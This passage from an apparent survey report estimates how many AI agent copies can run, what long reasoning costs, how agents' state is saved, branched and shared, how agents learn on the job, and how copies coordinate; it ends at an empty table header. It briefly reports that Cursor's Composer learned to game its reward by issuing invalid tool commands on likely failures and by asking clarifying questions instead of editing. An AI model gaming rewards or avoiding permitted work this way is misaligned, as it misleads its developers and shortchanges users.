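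Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, did the calculation for an actual model, GPT-4. *Counting AGIs* reproduces his calculation, which assumes a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. At 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, the training chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Davidson expected ten times as many copies with each new generation, because a model with ten times the weights, trained on ten times the data, needs 100 times the computation to train but only ten times as much per token. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a higher estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents by assuming that better algorithms would keep the price of a token roughly flat as models improved.

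Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In it, the leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. If speed and number were interchangeable, that would equal 50 million people thinking at normal speed. Dean warns that this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario's assumptions about capabilities. Dean's hardware forecast has held up reasonably well so far. It put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January 2026.

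Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's traffic that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. It converted these tokens into a number of digital workers in two ways. The first assumes that people think at perhaps 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, its output would equal that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

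The most recent estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers the whole world. Li and Bye use forecasts of 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to calculate how many chips can be made, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents on today's most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

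| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | What counts as one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Chips that train the first human-level system | Several hundred million | A human-level worker, for about a year |
| Davidson, 2023 | Chips that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 | Ten tokens a second |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Chips in use when human-level AI arrives | Perhaps 100 million | The output of one person |
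| Dean, 2025 | 6% of the leading company's chips in late 2027 | 1 million | A mind at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million | A day's human work, on tasks GPT-5 can do |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | All chips made possible by 2025–2027 memory shipments | 33 to 171 million | One session that never stops |

The rows count such different things that the spread between them is a poor measure of how far the forecasters disagree. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate shows that most of the uncertainty comes from how many tokens replace a day of human work. Depending on that figure, the number of copies ranges from 2.4 million to 80 million, even with the chips and the total number of tokens held fixed. Running a million copies also doesn't mean getting a million people's work, because doubling the number of workers usually less than doubles their output.

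### The cost of long reasoning

Most of these estimates assume that running one copy takes fairly little compute. The philosopher Toby Ord challenged this assumption in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Models had begun to get better results by reasoning at length before answering, and Ord considered what would happen if future gains came mainly from this. If the best performance takes 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The 160,000 instance-years in the illustrative calculation would shrink to 1,600, even if every attempt succeeded.

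Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. If so, a company could afford to demonstrate such a system, or let safety researchers study it, well before it could afford to run a large workforce of copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, also predicts that if developers rely on more inference, the first systems will cost more and fewer copies will run at once.

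Long reasoning is worth paying for because it can substitute for a larger training run. Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing inference tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing training fivefold (10<sup>0.7</sup>). By this rule, a company that wants the results of a training run 25 times as large must spend 100 times as much on every task, whereas it would pay for the larger run only once for all its instances.

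According to Ord, extra inference helps most with problems whose answers can be checked and with work that takes people a long time, and many methods for using it reach a plateau. But a company can choose how much inference to use on each task, so it needn't make 100 attempts at every routine email. If 1% of jobs take 100 attempts and the rest take one, the average is about two. The 160,000 instance-years would then fall to about 80,000, compared with 1,600 if every job took 100 attempts.

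Price trends give Ord some support. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the price of reaching any fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

### How fast the costs fall

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends to estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms let the same computation do about three times as much. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a company that could run only 1,600 copies of a system because each copy reasons at length could run 160,000 two years later.

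The number of copies that can be run would grow even if spending didn't. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If the first system able to do a certain job costs 100 times a person's wage, and its cost falls fourfold a year, it would match the wage after 3.3 years. Prices have fallen faster, by about 13 times a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, according to *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, the system would match the wage after 1.8 years. But part of the fall in prices came from competition among providers, which can't keep lowering prices indefinitely.

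The hardware part of the tenfold estimate agrees well with counts of chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, slightly below the 3.75 obtained by multiplying 1.5 by 2.5. The algorithmic part is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of six instead of three, which would bring the total to more than 20 times a year. A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, gives figures of 16 and 44 in a check on its main analysis. It measures how little training computation later models need to reach a level that earlier ones already reached, and leaves out proprietary models whose training computation is poorly known.

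Small differences in annual growth compound into large ones over several years. Effective compute that grows fivefold a year is 125 times as large after three years, compared with 1,000 times at tenfold and 8,000 at twentyfold. The number of copies may grow more slowly than effective compute. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more computation each, and developers may also use the additional computing power for research or for generating training data. Falling costs are therefore a good answer to Ord for any particular level of ability, but a weaker one for the newest system.

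### Many attempts at one problem

A company with spare chips can have many instances try the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 500 give more than 99%. Real gains are usually smaller because instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and more attempts don't help with a problem the model cannot solve.

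The formula also counts a success when nobody can tell which answer is right. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a test passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones would pass, so an answer that passes is right only about half the time. The company would need a better test to improve those odds, because another 10,000 attempts would leave them the same.

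Bradley Brown and colleagues measured both effects in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave a DeepSeek coding model a set of real software faults whose repairs could be tested automatically. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each and only one had to succeed. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On mathematics problems, Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts more than 95% of the time. But without an automatic test, the researchers had to choose among the answers by majority vote or by having another model score them. These methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, so they failed to select most of the extra correct answers.

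Those models are now old, and developers have since found ways to use far more inference. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching a plateau on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. o3 scored 76% to 88%, compared with 8% to 13% for o1-mini and o1-preview, another early reasoning model. o3 was also a better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computation.

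More recent successes have often come in fields with good tests. Genewein and colleagues list nearly a thousand security flaws that AI discovered and validated in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They also mention faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In drug research, AI agents now run tournaments to compare hypotheses about new uses for existing medicines, but the winning hypotheses still need laboratory testing.

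Repeated attempts also have to be worth the money. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer would cost $50 to $100. A hundred attempts would therefore cost $100 to $1,000, which would make sense if the engineer couldn't fix the fault, but rarely otherwise.

### Chips, power and demand

Memory is the tightest constraint on AI chip production, according to Li and Bye. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. Little is left to divert from other uses, so large increases have to come from new factories. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, a memory maker, expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

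Better chips have partly made up for this. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because new chips had more and faster memory and better connections. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives reasons for caution. In a test with a real model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the output that the method predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the GB300 could run eight times as many agents as the H200, an older Nvidia chip, while the next generation should run only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

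The AI chips that The Decoder counted in January 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. That is about 670 watts for the equivalent of one H100. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers ran on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, so at that rate each used about 46 watts, around twice as much as a human brain. Because the number of workers is uncertain, the power per worker could be anywhere from 1 to 800 watts. NVIDIA says its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, in a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro at one required speed.

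Even at 46 watts each, a billion digital workers would need 46 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and OpenAI forecasts low double-digit gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power supply will have grown 2.5-fold a year. Money could run short before electricity does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

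Customers want these chips too. In May 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the supply of tokens from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If both rates held for two years, supply would grow 12-fold and demand 100-fold. Prices for the best models would rise, and many users would have to turn to smaller ones. The demand figure is rough because it relies on counts of tokens from models of unknown size, and a token from a small model takes much less computation than one from a large model.

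Li and Bye see the opposite risk, that there could be more agents than paid work for them unless demand grows faster than it does now. If only a fifth of the computing power available through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

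If there were a glut of computing capacity, AI companies could cheaply run large numbers of agents on their own projects. In a shortage, each of those agents would cost them sales. If customers are waiting, OpenAI gives up about $7.80 an hour in sales for each instance of GPT-6.2 Astra it keeps for its own research.

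## Saving an agent's memory and sharing what it learned

An operator who has no work for an instance can save its agent state, give its chips to another instance and resume the first one weeks later. The operator can also start a hundred instances from the same saved state, and each will begin with what the first one knew about the job. How much learning can be saved or shared this way depends on where the agent keeps it, because most present models don't update their weights while they work.

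### What an operator has to save

The weights are usually the largest part of an agent's state, but all instances can share one stored copy. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with experience, divides the rest into the agent's scaffolding and its environment. The scaffolding holds the current context, notes and skills from earlier work, and a record of the plan and progress. The environment holds workspace files and the records in applications the agent uses. For example, a customer's database entry is part of the environment, but a summary of it in the agent's context is part of the scaffolding. To resume an instance exactly, an operator also needs the state of any open tools, such as a program that is still running, and the state of the random-number generator used to choose among likely tokens.

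The context can be stored as plain text or as a key-value cache. As text, 128,000 tokens take up about half a megabyte. The cache holds lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the model's layers compute for each token in the context. The chips read the cache for every new token, and the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. Kimi K2.6's cache for 128,000 tokens is 4.5 gigabytes, about 9,000 times as large as the text.

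An operator can delete the cache and recompute it from the text. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price of $8 per million input tokens, reading 128,000 tokens again costs about $1. At an illustrative disk price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 4.5-gigabyte cache costs 9 cents a month. A ten-gigabit link can load it in under four seconds. Keeping the cache in a chip's fast memory costs far more, because another instance could be using that memory.

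Storage becomes a serious problem only for very long memories. An instance that writes 54 tokens a second for the 2,000 hours of a human working year produces 389 million tokens. At Kimi K2.6's cache size per token, storing the cache for all of them would take 13.7 terabytes, slightly more than the fast memory of a rack of 72 GB200 chips. An agent therefore can't build up years of experience just by keeping it all in context. It has to condense the record, look things up in it or learn by updating its weights.

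### Pausing, rolling back, branching and preparing

In *Continual Learning Exam*, the agent hands in a piece of work and pauses while a separate evaluator checks the files and a snapshot of the applications. The agent then continues with its context and notes intact. An office agent that needs a signature could pause over a weekend in the same way, at almost no cost.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier state after a mistake. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model repeated attempts at tasks such as repairing faulty database queries. Every attempt began in a fresh session of the environment, so a failed one left no damage, but in some versions of the experiment the agent kept a transcript of the failure. An operator rolling back an agent can also choose whether it keeps its memory of the failure. Restoring the agent's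 memory along with the files removes the confusion left by a failed attempt, but the agent may then repeat the mistake.

The same experiments used branching. In each round, 16 instances started from the same context and weights and worked on the task in parallel. Branching saves the most work when the instances share a long first stage. Suppose an agent spends four hours finding the cause of a fault and then has ten possible half-hour repairs to test. Testing each repair in a branch from the saved state brings the total to 9 hours of work, including the first four. Ten instances that each started from nothing would need 45.

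An operator can also prepare one instance thoroughly and then copy it. AI providers already do a modest version of this with prompt caching, which lets many requests start from the stored cache of one long document. A company could go further and have one instance study its software for a week, then start a thousand more from its saved state. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on automated firms suggests that a company could do the same with teams, by saving a group of agents that had worked well together and putting copies of the whole group to work on a thousand projects. However, the copies would also start with any false beliefs the originals had picked up.

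These ideas are older than language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) details the rested-snapshot method that Sotala later cited. An employer would save an upload regularly to find its most productive moment, then run a disposable copy of that state for each short task. If the work required special knowledge, the employer would take a new snapshot after the upload had learned it and copy that one for the subtasks. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that took less than about an hour. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes similar workers called "spurs", short-lived copies that an upload splits off to do one task of perhaps a few hours. A spur then ends or retires to a much slower speed.

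Shulman recognised that many uploads would object to being deleted. He expected the method to favour groups of copies whose members would accept deletion for the group's sake, perhaps because they regarded it as no worse than forgetting an evening. He also suggested trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation.

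Long contexts affect language models in much the way fatigue would affect uploads. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a growing record of an agent's work dilutes the relevant information, slows inference and degrades the model's attention. The best time to take a snapshot is therefore probably after an instance has read what the job requires but before failed attempts and old results fill its context.

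### What restoring an agent doesn't undo

If a customer-service agent refunds $200 and its operator then restores it to a state saved before the refund, the customer still has the money, but the agent has no memory of paying it and might pay it again. Ten branches working on the same complaint could each pay the refund. To prevent this, an operator can hold back payments and emails until it has chosen one branch, or make the agent check the company's records before it acts. *Continual Learning Exam* avoids the problem by using 19 simulated applications whose databases are reset for each new task, but few companies have a simulation of their customers.

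A saved agent can also go out of date in storage. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when their knowledge stops being true. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Halfway through, some tables get new names and some columns change format. Leading systems often kept mistaken early beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. An agent restored from a month-old snapshot would face the same difficulty.

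### Passing on what one instance learned

The easiest way for an instance to share what it has learned is to write it down. Many agents keep notes or skill files (instructions for a particular kind of task), which the scaffolding loads into the context when they seem useful. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can read and edit such text and transfer it between agents. Sotala imagined digital minds exchanging self-contained modules for whole skills, and skill files are perhaps the nearest present equivalent. Different models can share these files, although they can't exchange weights directly.

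A shared memory gets longer as agents add to it. If each solved problem adds a 200-token note, 10,000 problems produce two million tokens, too much to load for every task. Retrieving only the ten most relevant notes keeps the length at 2,000 tokens, but the agent then has to find the right ones. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent learned while repairing one kind of programming fault. If all tasks share one memory, the rule may turn up in tasks where it doesn't apply.

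Developers can instead train the model on the pooled records of many instances. The resulting knowledge takes up no space in the context, and every instance that runs on the new weights has it. The coding company Cursor does this with its programming model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version for signs of deterioration. Cursor releases the new version if it passes, and the whole cycle takes about five hours.

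In a comparison test on live users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut response times by 10.3%. These gains are useful for a commercial product but modest compared with what a new employee learns in the first months of a job. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collect the data for the next training step.

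Bostrom once imagined a similar interval. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, a billion copies of a program synchronise their databases so that each has everything the others learned in the previous hour. Cursor's models gain much less, because training on users' reactions makes successful behaviour slightly more common but doesn't give one instance a memory of what another encountered.

Pooling can also spread bad lessons. Cursor at first discarded records in which Composer had issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. At one point it also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

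Other companies can now buy this kind of training. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own applications and retrain it automatically on feedback about its work. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models the subtleties of analysing contracts.

### Hinton's argument about bandwidth

Geoffrey Hinton has argued that digital models can share knowledge far more efficiently than people can. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes thousands of identical agents that each study different data and then share what they have learned by averaging. Each copy works out how it would like to change its weights, and all of them adopt the average change:

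$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

θ is the weights the copies start with, K is the number of copies, and Δ<sub>k</sub> is the change that copy k proposes. The method works because each weight has the same role in every copy. No two brains have matching connections, so people have to teach one another through words and examples.

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this. A ten-gigabit link could carry that in 100 seconds. At Lawrence's figure of 2,000 bits a minute, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 950 years to convey as much.

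The number of bits overstates how much knowledge the copies exchange. A 100,000-word manual contains about five million bits of text, so a trillion-bit update recording what a copy learned from it is about 200,000 times as large as the manual. People can also send each other the manual in an instant, but each of them has to study it for weeks to understand it. Copies that adopt an update don't have to do that studying, which seems a stronger argument than bandwidth.

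Averaging can also dilute what one copy learns. If one copy in a thousand learns how a particular customer likes reports to look, and the others don't change the weights involved, the average contains only a thousandth of the change. Developers largely avoid this problem in training, where copies study samples of the same data and combine their updates after every small step. Copies that had spent months learning different jobs might produce conflicting changes. Instances of most deployed models produce no changes at all, because their weights are frozen. Hinton's argument therefore applies better to training than to how working agents share experience.

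Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, doesn't require the two to have matching weights. Hinton says analog computers would have to pass on knowledge in a similar way, with a younger machine mimicking an older one, and he calls this slow and painful. It is easier for digital models because the teacher can produce examples continuously, and the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, not just from the token the teacher chose.

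Mirtaheri and colleagues tried a form of distillation in which a model teaches itself. The teacher is a slowly updated version of the model whose context also contains a successful attempt at the task or, if there was none, feedback on the failure. The student learns to give the same answers without that help, so the lesson moves from the context into the weights. The method had mixed effects when added to agents that already kept their past attempts in context.

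### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that frozen weights are the main reason companies can't use current models as ordinary employees. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes over a hundred hours spent building language-model tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were about five out of ten at these tasks and, unlike Patel's human editors, never got better. Patel thinks people are useful more for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements than for their raw intelligence.

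Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student who has never played tries once and fails. The teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

Patel grants that models learn within a session. After a user has rewritten a few of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions improve, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. A summary of the session preserves only part of the improvement. In the Dwarkesh Podcast version of the essay, Patel says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid a hard-won optimisation after summarising its context, because the summary left out why the optimisation had been made. Patel expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment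 would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people may learn at work much as models learn in training, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought that simple fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that something other than learning limited the agents on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, they were often just confused. Claude Fable 5.2's days-long engineering work gives this last point some support.

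Patel had not changed his mind about notes by August 2026. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeats the saxophone argument and adds an economic obstacle, since users with personal weights can't share the cost of reading them. By Patel's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips fully, so a single user with personal weights might get less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency. A large company could generate enough requests to justify its own version. Adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, would be cheaper to serve, but they might not hold everything the agent needed to learn.

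If models learn to improve on the job, copying will make that skill much more valuable. A human accountant learns from one career, while a model could combine what its copies learn in every office. Patel suggested in 2025 that such a model might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt noted that this could take longer if learning efficiently from few examples required a lot of computation. In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers would soon release early forms of continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He therefore didn't expect runaway gains for the first company to make progress on it.

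### How well agents learn from experience

By late 2026, researchers had begun to measure this kind of learning directly. A strong agent can score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compare each agent with a version of itself that starts every problem afresh. Their measure of learning is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

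where r is the average score with or without earlier experience and r<sub>max</sub> the highest possible average. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best system in the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context and no special memory software, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% at the highest cost of any system. Even the agents with their full history relied too much on recent problems and neglected older ones that had become relevant again, so having a useful lesson in context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Newer models have since superseded all those tested.

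*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on longer jobs. It consists of 120 tasks, each with five assignments from one professional role, and later assignments build on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer lists the faults that affect an old chip design, repairs them, and writes a notice to customers. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, compared with 33.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures are a limited measure of learning, because an agent that fails one assignment also fails all the later ones in that task, and there is no comparison with an agent that has no memory. Low scores may partly reflect how hard the work is.

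Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most direct comparison between learning in context and learning by updating weights. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of related tasks in four environments and scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without memory, the model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts. Keeping past attempts in context raised this to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which updated a small adapter to favour the better attempts, raised it only to 51.6%.

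So most of the improvement came from the context, which counts against Patel's argument, at least for work in text and code. But agents with past attempts in context looked fewer things up, and they often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. Training the weights partly restored those habits. The saxophone analogy may fit better here, since checking one's work is a habit and hard to teach through notes alone. The experiment covered only 109 tasks, with 21 to 44 in each environment, so it can't show what months of experience would do.

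### Forgetting

Developers don't let deployed models retrain freely, partly because new learning can overwrite old. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so a change that helps with one task can damage another. Researchers described this problem in 1989, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured the effect in a language model that learned several sets of facts in sequence. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. When each update also included some of the older material, a method called rehearsal, it retained 84.8%. Even with rehearsal, the model that learned in stages recalled 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all of them at once. Rehearsal also requires keeping the old material and training on it again.

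Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build a trillion-weight system that never stops learning.

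Operators can also keep a digital agent's old weights, a remedy that people lack. If an update makes a model worse at contracts, a law firm can go back to the previous version or send contracts to one version and everything else to another. Either option limits the damage, but using two versions splits the agent's knowledge between them. The firm also has to notice the loss, and tests like those Cursor runs before each release can find only the kinds of deterioration they are designed to detect.

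### Learning by watching

A model trained to imitate recordings of skilled work can draw the wrong conclusions from them. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, explains that this can happen when the expert knows something that the recording leaves out.

Suppose that one of two servers has failed, and a colleague phones an engineer to say which. The engineer restarts that server and closes the case. In a hundred records of such cases, the engineer always restarts the faulty server, but the phone calls aren't recorded. A model trained on these records to predict the engineer's actions can't tell which server failed, so it will restart the wrong one about half the time. Because the restarted server was always the faulty one in the records, the model may then treat its own choice as evidence that it restarted the right server, and close the case without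 checking. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a delusion.

More recordings of the same kind won't help, because they all leave out the phone call. The model has to treat its own actions as choices, not as evidence about the hidden fact, and learn only from what happens next. One way to teach this is to let the model act during training and have an expert correct it. Cursor's method has a similar advantage, because it trains Composer on the results of its own actions.

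Digital agents can be better teachers than people because an operator can save everything in an instance's context, including the equivalent of a phone call. Another instance can then learn from the same information the first one acted on. A human expert can't supply such a complete record, since much of what the expert knows never gets written down.

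## How well copies work together

A company that runs a thousand copies of a model still has to coordinate them. Writers on digital agents have often expected this to be easy, because copies could share the same goals and understand one another well. The gain could be large, since conflicting interests and misunderstandings waste a great deal of effort in human organisations. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. By late 2026, researchers had tested many teams built from copies of a single model, with mixed results.

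### The case for perfect cooperation

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people often fail to produce things that benefit everyone, because each member can enjoy the benefit without contributing. Economists call this free riding. Suppose someone in a team of 100 could spend an hour repairing a shared tool, which would save every member two minutes. The team would save 200 minutes for 60 minutes of work, but the person who did the repair would lose 58 minutes, so a purely selfish person would leave it to someone else.

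Sotala thought designers might build minds without any self-interest, especially if many copies existed and losing one did little harm to the group's purpose. Such copies would repair a shared tool without a manager or contract requiring it. They might also misunderstand one another less, because they would attach the same concepts to the same words. Sotala acknowledged that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now.

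In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom defines a "copy clan" as a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, and expects it to avoid the coordination problems of human groups. But the common goal is part of his definition, so the passage doesn't show that copies would have one.

Shulman described how an employer could keep copies of an upload loyal. The employer would save an upload whose loyalties were known, test copies of it exhaustively, and delete each working copy before its experiences could change its values. Shulman called a group whose members would accept this a superorganism. It could staff an entire bureaucracy or police force with workers who shared the same aims. Two states that distrusted each other could send copies to joint inspection teams and regularly return them to a saved state so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman warned that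 the same methods could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently.

Patel applied the idea to companies in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on fully automated firms, and was 25% confident that it roughly described how such firms would work. In the essay, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every code change and handle every negotiation according to a single plan. Nonstop output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs $68,000 a year, so 30,000 such managers would cost about $2 billion a year, plus the cost of their input.

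Patel argued that this firm would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for employees pursuing something other than their employer's interests. It might also grow very large. According to the economist Ronald Coase, companies exist to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work through the market, so cheaper coordination inside a company should favour bigger ones. But Patel also thought that a firm's plans could drift away from what customers want unless profits and losses corrected them, and that shareholders would understand far less about the business than its AI managers did. The principal-agent problem between owners and managers would then be worse, even if it disappeared among the managers.

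### Same weights, same goal, same information

Copies of a model have the same weights, but they needn't have the same goal or information. A copy's goal depends largely on its instructions. If a buyer and a seller each send a copy of the same model to negotiate a price, the two copies have opposite goals. Copies with identical instructions can also compete, for example if each is told to finish its own job as soon as possible. Copies also have different information once they start different work, because each has its own context.

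Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that giving every copy the same information can cause a different problem. Sixteen agents running the same model each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. In one version, nine agents remained for the last round, when server A could take six jobs and server B two. The researchers showed all nine the same record of a successful request to A.

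Each group of nine agents could have completed eight jobs. But in all 24 groups that ran Claude Haiku 5.5 with a description of how the server might recover, all nine agents chose A, so six jobs succeeded and B went unused. Any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance at A, but all nine had the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. If each agent had independently picked A with 75% probability, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

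A shared goal wouldn't have been enough to prevent this, because nine identical agents that all wanted to maximise the group's total would still need a way to decide which of them should go to B. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private number without saying how to use it. When the numbers within a group differed, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and completed more jobs, but Haiku 5.5 agents did not. In practice a company would probably use a scheduler, ordinary software that assigns each job to a server. That would work well, but the agents' similarity would contribute nothing to the coordination.

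### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of teams with single agents. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In one design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In another, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and a fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Teams in the main tests had up to four agents, and each team had the same total computation limit as a single agent.

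| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with the best team design | Relative change with the worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
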